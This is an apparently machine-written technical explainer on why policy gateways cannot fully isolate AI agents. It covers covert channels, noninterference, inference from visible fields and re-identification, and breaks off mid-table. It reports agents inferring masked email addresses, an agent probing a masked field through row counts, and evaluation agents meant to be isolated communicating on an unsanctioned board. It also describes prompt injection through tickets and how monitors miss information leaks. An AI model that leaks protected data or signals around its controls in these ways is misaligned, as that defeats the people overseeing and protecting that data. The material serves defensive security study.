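# Limits of gateway-based isolation for AI agents: side channels, inference from allowed fields, and agents acting through permitted tools

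## How a policy gateway controls an agent's access

A policy gateway is software that stands between an AI agent and the data and tools the agent uses. It checks each request against written rules. Depending on the rules, it blocks the request, narrows it, or removes part of the answer before the agent receives it. Organisations install gateways because agents usually have much broader access than their jobs require.

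A gateway can do all of this correctly and still leak protected information. An agent may work out a hidden value from the values it can see, combine many permitted answers into a forbidden one, or learn something from a refusal or a delay. It may also pass information on through a tool it is allowed to use.

### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT and Claude, with tools, credentials and an objective. It chooses which actions to take towards that objective (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026).

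A tool call is a structured request by which an agent asks another system to read data or perform an action. Many agents make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a replacement for the separate connections developers had to build for each new data source. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the inputs it accepts. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent calls "get_weather" with the location "New York" and receives the temperature and cloud cover as text. That text is added to the model's context, which is all the information the model has to work from when it chooses its next step.

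The Model Context Protocol project describes its July 2026 revision as stateless (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol no longer links one call to the next. This makes calls easier to route through a gateway, but an operator who wants to judge a series of calls has to make the gateway keep its own history.

A credential is the password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of what the caller may do. Many web services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard under which a user approves "scopes", each of which permits a type of operation. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) that a scope does not specify a particular act within that type. A bank can ask the user to grant the TRANSFER permission, but it has no scope for "transfer $100 to Bob". An agent that needs to make only that payment therefore gets permission to send any amount to anyone.

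The gap between what a task needs and what a permission allows can be large. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with a classic access token. To summarise the open issues of one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools, but the token opens about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured this gap using the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Listing the account summaries in Google Analytics takes a single operation, yet the narrowest permission that allows it covers 73. The gap can be smaller for some tasks, such as editing a channel message in Microsoft Teams, for which one sufficient permission covers only 6 operations, though another covers 265.

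A user could issue a narrower credential for each task, but the next task needs different access, and repeated approval requests wear people down. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, a rate at which approval provides very little protection.

People also have wider access than they need, and organisations have lived with that for decades, but people and agents use that access differently. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) observe in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that a human opens a record on a screen and chooses what to take elsewhere, whereas an agent can read every record within reach straight into its context. The credential is valid for each of those reads, and the service receiving the requests cannot distinguish the few that the job requires.

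### A support desk behind a gateway

Suppose a company uses an agent to triage support tickets. The agent reads new tickets, sets their priority, assigns them to an engineer and sends the customer a first reply. It has five tools, one each for searching tickets, opening a ticket, looking up a member of staff, updating a ticket and posting a reply.

Each ticket holds a number, a title, the customer's description of the problem, the product, a priority, an opening date, the assigned engineer's name and private notes. Engineers write these notes for each other, and the notes may mention a security flaw that the company has not yet fixed or a customer's dispute over a contract. The staff directory lists names, job titles, departments, offices and email addresses.

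The agent's credential opens all of this, for every team in the company. The company wants the agent to see less, and its gateway therefore applies three rules:

- the agent receives tickets from its own team only;
- the gateway strips the private notes, so that the field disappears from the response;
- the gateway masks staff email addresses, so that the field stays but a placeholder takes the place of the value.

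The data left after these removals is a minimised response. Millstone and colleagues tested their gateway in a similar set-up, with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow (two widely used ticketing systems) that contained protected notes and a directory of email addresses.

### One call through the gateway, step by step

Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, meaning that the rules sit outside the agent's reach. If the rules were in the agent's instructions, the same model that reads untrusted text would also have to enforce the rules on itself. Suppose the support agent asks for the 500 most recent open tickets.

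The gateway first has to establish which agent is calling. The platform that runs the agent attaches its identity to the call, separately from the arguments that the agent writes. Otherwise an agent could claim to be another agent with looser rules. The ticketing system cannot identify the agent itself, because in an MCP arrangement it typically receives only the identity of the server that forwards the request. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes such systems authorising requests on the server's identity alone.

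A connector then translates the call into terms the rules can use: the requester, the action, the resource, and the records and fields involved. A rule can only govern what the connector recognises. This is difficult because MCP does not require tools to declare the structure of their output. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers did so. For the rest, someone has to write the description and keep it up to date.

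Next the gateway permits, denies or holds the call. It denies every call by default, and only the owner policy can grant access. The party responsible for the data writes this policy, which sets the most that any agent may receive. A second policy may narrow that limit for a particular agent. The gateway holds calls that need an outside decision. For example, a change to a top-priority ticket might wait for the on-call engineer. While the call waits, the gateway sends nothing to the ticketing system, and if no decision arrives by the deadline, the call fails. The agent receives only a failure or "pending" status, without the name of the rule or the reason.

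If the gateway permits the call, it narrows the query before passing it on. The agent searched for open tickets, most recent first, and the gateway adds the condition that they belong to this team. The agent asked for 500 tickets, but the policy allows 100 at a time, so the gateway lowers the limit to 100. If a call changes data, a write guard removes any field the agent may not alter. The gateway adds the real credential only after these steps, so the agent never holds it.

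When the tickets come back, the gateway tests each one against the owner's conditions and the agent's conditions, and drops any that fail either. This check is needed even after the narrowed query because some systems cannot apply the condition themselves. The gateway filters the tickets before it removes any fields, so a rule can use a field that the agent will never see.

The gateway then filters the fields. If *F*₁ is the set of fields that the owner policy keeps and *F*₂ the set that the agent's policy keeps, the agent gets only the overlap, *F*₁ ∩ *F*₂. The private notes are in neither set, so the gateway strips them. When the agent looks up an engineer in the directory, the same step replaces the email address with a placeholder. The gateway can also use pattern masking, which searches free text for things that look sensitive, such as a password that a customer has pasted into the description.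 Stripping a field or masking its whole value is exact, but pattern masking finds only what matches the pattern, and Millstone and colleagues promise only best effort for it.

Last, the gateway cleans the envelope, which is everything around the records, including the total number of matches, the marker for the next page, and error messages. If the ticketing system counts matches before the gateway filters them, the agent can work out from the total how many tickets it did not receive. Millstone and colleagues require the connector to make such details safe, refuse the call, or document the leak that remains. The response then enters the agent's context, and the gateway logs what it did.

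The rules within a stage can run in any order, although the stages themselves cannot. Rules are combined by joining conditions with "and", taking the lower of two limits, or keeping only the items that appear on both lists. Each of these operations gives the same result in any order and can only narrow access. Millstone and colleagues use this to prove that an agent's policy can never widen what the owner allows. The proof assumes that the identity is genuine, that the connector describes the data correctly, and that the call cannot bypass the gateway. It covers each call separately, so it does not limit what an agent can infer by comparing several responses.

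### What current products offer

Commercial and open-source gateways are now common. *GatewayBench* (2026), a test platform for MCP gateways, compares seven, including Amazon's AgentCore and the open-source LiteLLM. Products differ considerably in how many of the stages above they cover.

Redpanda sells a gateway of its own, and the feature that trims responses is in preview. According to Redpanda's *Shape Tool Data with Data Policies*, an administrator can keep, mask or drop each field, restrict the arguments that a caller sends, and filter items out of a list. There are four ways to mask:

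- replace the value with a placeholder;
- show only its first or last characters;
- rewrite it according to a pattern;
- replace it with a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input.

The hash is designed to preserve some information, so an agent that sees the same code on two tickets can tell that they concern the same person.

By default, fields that no rule mentions pass through unchanged, so a new field in the ticketing system reaches the agent until somebody notices it. An administrator can reverse this with an allowlist mode, which lets through only the fields marked "keep". When the gateway cannot enforce a rule, it denies the call rather than sending the data untrimmed. A strict rule also denies the call if the field it should hide is missing, because the field may have come back under another name.

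Another company, Tuskira, offers an open-source gateway that focuses on the first stages of the pipeline. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* explains that the agent sends a gateway key and a profile name with each request. The gateway checks whether that profile may use the tool, then fetches the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing request. It also shows the agent a shortened list of tools and refuses calls to any tool not on it. However, if the administrator has not tied a key to a profile, the caller can name any profile, which a trustworthy identity is meant to prevent.

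### Who might learn something they should not

A leak needs somebody to receive it. In the support-desk example there are five candidates, and they see different things.

- The agent sees every minimised response, every refusal and how long each call took. It can make further calls in light of what it has learned.
- The person who instructs the agent sees its answers. This may be an employee who has no right to read the private notes and who asks the agent about them, in one question or in twenty.
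- The author of a text that the agent reads, such as a customer who writes a ticket, sees nothing at first. But that author can plant an instruction in the ticket (known as prompt injection) and try to have the agent send something back.
- The recipient of the agent's output, such as the customer who gets the reply, sees whatever the agent chose to include.
- An outsider who watches the network traffic cannot read encrypted messages, but can still see when they pass and how large they are.

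One person can fill several of these positions. The customer who opens a ticket is also the one who receives the reply.

Millstone and colleagues note that an agent with no bad intent can read a secret with one tool and send it to an outside recipient with another while doing exactly what someone asked. They therefore treat the agent as untrusted, and their guarantees do not depend on whether it makes a call because of an attack, a mistake or ordinary work on a task.

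### Complete mediation

All the controls described so far depend on complete mediation, meaning that every relevant request and response passes through the gateway. The principle goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

A gateway can easily lose control of an agent's access. If the support agent runs on a laptop that also holds an engineer's password for the ticketing system, the agent can bypass the gateway. It can also do so if the administrator hides a tool from the agent's list but leaves it open to anyone who knows its name. The released version of Millstone and colleagues' gateway handles only complete responses, so a system that streams its answers piece by piece would need to be handled separately.

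These are serious failures, and the remedy is to close the bypass. The leaks that matter here remain even when no bypass exists. Complete mediation guarantees that the gateway can inspect each message, but the messages it allows through may still reveal something about what it withheld, through their combined content, number, size and timing. Millstone and colleagues treat timing, shared caches and attempts to work out the rules by probing as outside the scope of their design, and they list inference from permitted query results as a remaining risk.

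### Side channels and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program written by someone else. Even if the customer has blocked all unauthorised access, the service might pass the data to the service's owner, and unlike a wrong result, such a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. An agent behind a gateway is in much the same position as the service. It must receive some data to be useful, and the difficulty is controlling where that data can go next.

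Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data to its owner. It could write the data into a file that the owner will read later, or hide a few bits in the bill. It could also use file locks, because many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A service with permission only to read a file can hold it open to mean 1 or leave it closed to mean 0, and the owner finds out which by trying to open it for writing. With two more files as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and one to acknowledge it, the service can send a whole stream of bits without writing anything. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the machine, and another program can recover the message by measuring changes in the machine's speed. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the data through as long as the service has some effect on the speed.

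Lampson sorted these routes into three groups. Storage channels use something that one program can change and another can read, such as the files and locks. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but also carry some extra. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are "not intended for information transfer at all". Later writers extended "covert channel" to include storage. This broader sense, a by-product of a system that somebody deliberately uses to send information, is the useful one for agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 evaluation agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

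A side channel is an observable by-product, such as timing or message size, that depends on protected information and can reveal it even when nobody is trying to send it. For example, if the support desk's gateway takes longer to answer when a ticket has many private notes to strip, anyone who can time the response learns something about the notes. A covert channel uses such by-products to send information deliberately, as when an agent spaces out its calls so that a person watching the traffic can read a message in the gaps. The distinction matters for defence because a deliberate sender can repeat the signal and correct errors until it gets through.

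The simplest way to prevent leaks is to forbid the confined program to call anything else. Lampson considered this rule impractical, and it would be equally impractical for an agent, whose purpose is to call tools. He instead proposed letting the customer specify in advance what goes into each channel. The bill would follow a published formula, and the operating system would slow the program down or add unnecessary disk activity so that its load matched the customer's specification. He admitted that this could take a lot of resources, and that no rigorous method was likely to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested a less resource-intensive option, limiting how much information a covert channel could carry.

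## What removing a field guarantees

When the support desk's gateway strips the private notes from a ticket, the company knows that the response doesn't contain the text of the notes. The company may also want a guarantee that nothing the agent sees depends on what the notes say, which is a stronger requirement. Millstone and colleagues claim only the first guarantee for their gateway, and they warn that removing a value from one response does not prove that the value had no influence on anything else.

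### Comparing two runs

The stronger condition is noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines for a computer with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group can see. If *P*(*w*) is the command sequence *w* with every command from group *G* removed, then each protected user outside the group must see the same output after *w* as after *P*(*w*), for every *w*. For example, if a file did not exist at the start, and the people who can create and edit it must not interfere with a certain user, then the system must always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after the others have created it.

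For a gateway it is easier to vary the stored data than the commands. Let *n* be the private notes and *d* all the other data that people have entered. Let *V*(*d*, *n*) be everything the agent sees when it makes a given series of calls, including the number and order of the tickets, the error messages and the delays. The notes do not interfere with the agent if

*V*(*d*, *n*) = *V*(*d*, *n*′) for every *d* and every pair of notes *n* and *n*′.

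Suppose the ticketing system automatically raises a ticket's priority to "highest" when its notes contain the word "vulnerability". In one run, the notes report a vulnerability in the login page. In the other, they are empty, and everything else that staff and customers have entered is the same. The gateway strips the notes from both responses, but the agent sees the priority "highest" in the first run and "normal" in the second, so noninterference fails. Inspecting only one of the responses would not reveal this failure.

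Now suppose that an engineer reads the notes and raises the priority by hand. The priority is then part of *d*, which stays fixed while the notes change, so the condition holds. Noninterference is much stronger than absence, but an agent that knows how engineers behave can still guess from "highest" that the notes contain something serious. Goguen and Meseguer say explicitly that their approach does not address the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information.

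### Why inspecting one run is not enough

A gateway can observe only the current run. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor must base its decisions on the steps of the current run so far, so it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some identifiable bad thing never happens. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, block any attempt to send. Access control is another safety property, since the bad thing is an operation that the requester has no right to perform.

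Information flow is different, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A run that outputs 1 could have come from this program or from one that always outputs the secret bit. A policy on information flow must therefore judge sets of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a hyperproperty. The condition in the ticket example is a 2-safety hyperproperty, which means that two finite runs are enough to prove a violation.

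Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this to agents. They consider a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let its offers depend on why the user is busy. The same slots are free in two runs, but one busy slot holds a confidential interview in one run and an ordinary meeting in the other. The assistant offers a different free slot in each run. Either offer is acceptable by itself, and only comparing them shows that the hidden reason influenced the assistant's choice.

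Their proof relies on the rule comparing runs that match in everything the assistant may use and requiring them to disclose the same thing. A single run always passes because it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag any single run, and it misses every violation. This is true however the monitor reaches its decisions, so a better language model would not help. When Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge such a case one action at a time, the models almost always approved it, but they flagged it when they saw both runs together. None of the six agent guardrails in the survey compares runs.

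Even comparing two runs may be inconclusive, because a language model can offer different slots in each by chance. An auditor would then have to compare how often each offer occurs over many runs, which gives statistical evidence but not certainty.

### What static analysis and strict rules can secure

Monitors can still enforce many rules about a single run, including rules that need a memory of earlier calls. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate acting before each tool call can enforce exactly those safety policies that its memory can track. Examples are a daily cap on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. Letting the gate rewrite calls as well as block them does not extend this set. The result assumes that the gate can reliably tell whether a condition holds, but a rule against emailing personal information relies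 on a classifier, which makes mistakes.

Memory can matter a lot in practice. In a test by Pandey and colleagues, a live agent combined individually permitted actions in a way that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's request made no measurable difference, but one that took account of the combination eliminated the failures.

Noninterference itself requires a different approach, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code to reason about all its possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a method called self-composition, in which the analyst joins a program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed. Both halves start with the same public values but may have different secrets. If the analyst can prove that the public values are still equal at the end, the secrets have not affected them. This turns a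 question about two runs into one about a single run of a larger program, which ordinary proof methods can handle.

For the support desk, such a proof would have to cover both the gateway and the ticketing system, which contains the automatic priority rule. It would not have to cover the language model, because the model's output cannot depend on the notes if nothing that reaches the model does. However, a company that buys its ticketing system usually does not have the code to analyse. The checks available for the gateway's own rules prove much less. Millstone and colleagues explain that an analyser for Cedar, the policy language they use, can find contradictory or ineffective rules but cannot determine what an agent may infer from the remaining data.

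The other option is a conservative rule. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter policy that rules out information flow but also stops some harmless runs. For instance, the gateway could block all replies to customers once the agent has opened any ticket. This would prevent notes from leaking through replies, but the agent could no longer do its job.

A more practical strict rule would give the agent a copy of the ticket database without the notes or anything the system calculates from them. The agent would lose the automatic priorities and keep the rest. Pandey and colleagues mention a similar established technique, which runs a program once for each security level.

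### Allowing some information out

Strict noninterference would forbid many useful systems. Even a failed login reveals that the password is not the one the person typed. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands survey policies for deliberately releasing secret information and sort them by what is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when.

Under one such policy, delimited release, the owner of the data lists the facts that may come out. Two runs must look the same to an observer whenever those facts are the same in both. For example, if a company publishes its average salary, an outside observer must not be able to tell two payrolls apart unless their averages differ.

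The support desk could decide that the agent may know whether a ticket's notes contain the word "vulnerability". If *r*(*n*) is the yes-or-no answer, the requirement becomes

*V*(*d*, *n*) = *V*(*d*, *n*′) whenever *r*(*n*) = *r*(*n*′).

The automatic priority rule now passes. A response that revealed which page had the vulnerability would still fail.

Limiting how much of a value is released may not be enough if the policy doesn't specify who chooses which part. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may release four digits of a card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can get the whole number by asking for different ones over several purchases. A gateway that shows only the last characters of a value has a similar weakness if another tool shows the first ones.

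Suppose a policy allows the agent to see a hash of each email address, and no two addresses share a hash. Delimited release then treats the address itself as released, because two runs have the same hash only if they have the same address. The definition doesn't account for how hard the hash is to reverse, so a company that masks values by hashing them needs a separate argument that an attacker cannot reverse the hash.

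Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, adapt noninterference with permitted leakage to language-model agents. Let *O* be text that an attacker has influenced, such as a ticket, and let *O*₀ be a harmless text. *L* gives the information that the policy allows the agent to use, and Bad(*Y*) = 1 means that the agent's output *Y* breaks the policy. The agent satisfies the definition if, for every efficient attacker,

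| Pr[Bad(*Y*) = 1 given *O*] − Pr[Bad(*Y*) = 1 given *O*₀] | ≤ ε whenever *L*(*O*) = *L*(*O*₀).

When two texts contain the same permitted information, the attacker's text may raise the chance of a violation by at most ε. The definition uses probabilities because a language model's output varies from run to run. It is narrower than the condition on *V*, which covers everything an observer can see, because it concerns only one kind of bad event.

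The choice of bad event therefore matters. Alpay and Alpay plant a marker string in a record that the agent must not disclose, and check whether the marker appears in the output. The marker's presence shows a leak, but the agent may also have paraphrased the secret without repeating the marker, so a score of zero does not prove zero leakage.

The experiment was small, with two small Qwen3 models and eight attacks per model in each setting. In the confidentiality test, the marker leaked in 3 of 16 runs without any defence, in 9 of 16 when the prompt labelled the untrusted text as data, and in none when the software removed the marker before the model received the text. Sixteen runs per setting are too few to show that labels increase leaks. The result for removal is more dependable because a model can only output a string it has never received by inventing it. If the probability of that is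 at most δ, so is the probability of an exact leak. For a long random marker, δ is practically zero, but it can be large for a value that follows a familiar pattern.

### What the gateway's designers prove

The theorems of Millstone and colleagues concern the gateway's rules. For each call, the gateway turns the matching rules into a plan, which specifies whether the call may proceed, how to narrow it, and what to keep in the response. They prove that the order of the rules doesn't change the plan. They also prove that once the data's owner has permitted a call, adding a restriction never widens the plan, meaning that the new plan permits nothing that the old one didn't. An agent's policy can therefore never widen the owner's grant.

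Besides a genuine identity, an accurate connector and complete mediation, the proofs require four conditions:

- The policies, the data descriptions and the credential stay fixed during the comparison, and denial remains the default.
- When the gateway adds a condition to a search, the ticketing system must apply both the old condition and the new one. If the connector cannot ensure this, it must deny the call.
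- The gateway may drop a field from an update only if the stored value then stays as it was.
- The approval of a held call covers only the exact call that the approver reviewed.

Rule order does not matter for masks either, but the guarantee against widening does not cover partial masks. A mask that shows the first two characters of a value and one that shows the last two reveal different things, so neither is narrower. The guarantee also does not mean that a narrower plan always returns a subset of the same records. If the owner's policy returns the 100 most recent tickets and the agent's policy adds "this team only", the page may fill up with older tickets from that team, which the owner's policy alone would have left for a later page. More importantly, none of the theorems compares two runs with different secrets, so they do not establish noninterference, and Millstone and colleagues do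 not claim that they do.

### How the gateway performed

Millstone and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their gateway. Their employer, Redpanda, has a commercial interest in the result because its gateway product became generally available in June 2026 (Redpanda, *Governing AI agents in production*, 2026). The researchers have released their tasks, transcripts and analysis code, so others can recompute the figures.

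The experiment used 71 tasks on the simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, and four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 combinations of model and set-up attempted every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents whose prompt contained six rules on handling data and agents that had the same prompt and the gateway. Other agents had neither the rules nor the gateway.

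A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed that protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had completed the task. A trial counted as safe and useful if the agent used the expected tools and completed the permitted work without a trace failure or any other disclosure of a protected fact.

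| Outcome, all four models | No rules or gateway | Rules in the prompt | Rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

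The drop from 57.6% to 0.2% comes mostly from keeping data out of the agent's context. Prompt rules hardly changed how much data reached the context, but they greatly reduced disclosure in the answers. The gateway's further reduction in disclosure, from 3.7% to 0.2%, was small in absolute terms. Exposure in the context still matters because an agent that has read a secret can pass it on in a later call.

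Most scenarios had only one task, but some had up to 12 related ones, so Millstone and colleagues also compared the set-ups task by task and gave each scenario equal weight. On this measure, the gateway reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

Fulfilment fell because the gateway stopped work that the policy did not allow. The designers expected it to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the judge gave no credit on those 12. Fulfilment was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the gateway trimmed something and 90.0% on the five that it should have passed unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work. Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points in the equally weighted comparison (interval 9.5 to 35.2), and by 19.1 points with GPT-5 as the judge.

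A further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the controls in stages. Controls on calls and whole records prevented trace failures in 46.7% of trials. Adding field stripping raised the rate to 69.4%, and adding masking and limits on writing raised it to 88.6%. Adding pattern masking, which is only best effort, raised it to 100% on these tasks.

On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the gateway. The attacker did not know the gateway's policy and did not probe the connectors for faults, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

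Millstone and colleagues also compared the gateway with an output reviewer, a second model that reads the agent's messages and can replace unsafe ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of trials with the reviewer had trace failures and 19.7% were safe and useful, compared with none and 63.0% with the gateway. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls. The comparison favours the gateway by design, because data entering the context counts as a failure and the reviewer acts only after that happens. But the reviewer also did worse on plain fulfilment (58.7% against 66.2%), because it sometimes replaced useful answers with refusals.

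The simulated systems were simpler than real ones. They had no rich text, and the trials did not test access across customers. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated search also mishandled the combined conditions that the gateway sent, which broke a requirement of the proofs. Leaving these trials out changes the reduction in trace failures only slightly, to 40.5 points. The judgements of usefulness are less certain than the log-based results, because no human checked them. The two judges agreed on fulfilment in 87.2% of trials and on disclosure in 94.5%. Agreement on disclosure was high mainly because most answers disclosed nothing, and the judges were much less consistent about the answers that did.

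Some information still got through in the 1,065 trials with the full gateway. Four answers contained a staff email address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent used row counts to test guesses about a masked field.

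## Inferring hidden fields from the fields that remain

In trials by Millstone and colleagues, agents worked out four email addresses that the gateway had correctly masked, and all four appeared in the final answers. Two of the four agents had a prompt with rules on handling data. Some of the agents wrote out the address while explaining why they would not disclose it.

Four in 1,065 trials is a low rate, but it counts only the addresses that appeared in final answers, not those an agent could have worked out if asked.

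### How a visible field changes the odds

Let *H* be a statement about a hidden field, such as "the private notes describe a security flaw", and let *v* be the value of a visible field. Bayes' rule gives the odds on *H* for someone who has seen *v*:

P(*H* | *v*) / P(not *H* | *v*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*v* | *H*) / P(*v* | not *H*)]

The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing *v*. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more common *v* is when *H* is true than when it is false. If the two fields are unrelated, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The more strongly they are related, the further the ratio is from 1.

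Suppose that the notes describe a security flaw in 2% of the support desk's tickets, and that engineers give the priority "highest" to 90% of those tickets and to 5% of the others. In a batch of 1,000 tickets, 20 involve a flaw and 18 of those have the highest priority, as do 49 of the other 980. An agent that sees "highest" can therefore put the probability of a flaw at about 27% (18 of 67), up from 2%.

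Now suppose the agent also sees that the ticket belongs to an engineer on the security team, which is 30 times as common for tickets with a flaw as for others, whatever their priority. The odds rise to 540 to 49, a probability of about 92%. The second field would add less if it overlapped with the first, for example because the security team marks all its own tickets "highest".

The agent reaches 92% without receiving any of the notes. Noninterference does not rule out this kind of inference, since engineers may set both fields by hand. The email addresses are an extreme case. Once the agent knows the name and the format, only one address is likely, and the main exceptions are people who share a name.

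An observer needs some idea of the likelihood ratio to make such an inference. An agent can get it from earlier tickets or from the general knowledge its language model acquired in training.

### Quasi-identifiers and the governor's hospital record

Sometimes the hidden field is the person's name, and the observer recovers it through linkage, which means matching the record against an outside source. Linkage relies on a quasi-identifier, which *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) defines as a set of fields that contains no name or address but together single out one person, or almost do.

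In the best-known case, from the 1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees after deleting the direct identifiers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Governor William Weld lived in Cambridge and was in the hospital data. Sweeney reports in *k-anonymity* (2002) that six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Matching on these three fields linked his name to a medical record.

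Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that ZIP code, sex and full birth date could single out 87% of the US population. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not determine why the results differed, but suspected that the 1990 figures by ZIP code grouped ages too coarsely.

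In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) questions how certain the match was. The voter list covered about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code. The chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or about 62%.

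That figure doesn't account for the voter list, which had already ruled out the registered men. About 35% of adults in Cambridge were missing from the list. If the same share of these men were missing, about 61 were unaccounted for, and the chance that Weld was unique rises to about 85%. Barth-Jones also points out that the press had reported Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony, the name of the hospital and his discharge the next day. Those facts were enough to find the record without the voter list. The press coverage makes the case less typical, but it also shows that a news report can serve as the outside source.

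A later test by Sweeney gives a better idea of how accurate re-identification is. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The records were too incomplete to name the rest. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as matches.

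### Netflix ratings

Quasi-identifiers can include non-demographic data, such as film ratings. Netflix published customers' ratings for the Netflix Prize competition, replacing each customer's name with an anonymous number. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked some of these ratings to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method compares two lists of ratings and dates, gives more weight to films that few people have rated, and accepts the best match only if it is clearly better than the second best.

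Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data, gave the agent a few ratings from one of them, and asked it to find that user. They had altered about half of these ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had plain-language instructions and could run code but not search the web. The table compares the results with the 2008 method, at the better of the two settings that Ko and colleagues tried.

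| Ratings known | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With four or more ratings, the older method is already so accurate that a language model adds little. With only two, GPT-5 did better than the older method, while Claude 4.5 did worse and its results varied widely between samples. A pool of 1,000 people is also much easier to search than the full dataset. The main change is that matching takes less effort, since the agents did not need a specialist to design the method.

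The support desk could have the same problem if its gateway replaced each customer's name with a hash. The hash would link all of a customer's tickets, just as Netflix's anonymous numbers linked each subscriber's ratings. Each ticket adds a product, a date and a description that somebody could match against an outside source.

### k-anonymity

One defence is to make sure that nobody's quasi-identifier is unique. Sweeney's *K-Anonymity* defines a release as k-anonymous if each person's information is indistinguishable from that of at least *k* − 1 others in the release. The publisher usually achieves this by making values coarser, such as giving a birth year instead of a date, and by dropping records that are still unusual. An observer who knows someone's quasi-identifier then finds at least *k* matching records and cannot tell which is the right one.

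This protects the link between a person and a record, but the observer may not need that link. Sweeney's 2000 paper contains a small table of twelve patients with their race, birth date, sex, ZIP code and medical problem. If the publisher cuts the birth dates to years and drops the two patients who are still unique, the remaining ten form five pairs, and the table is 2-anonymous:

| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Medical problems in the pair |
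|---|---|---|---|---|
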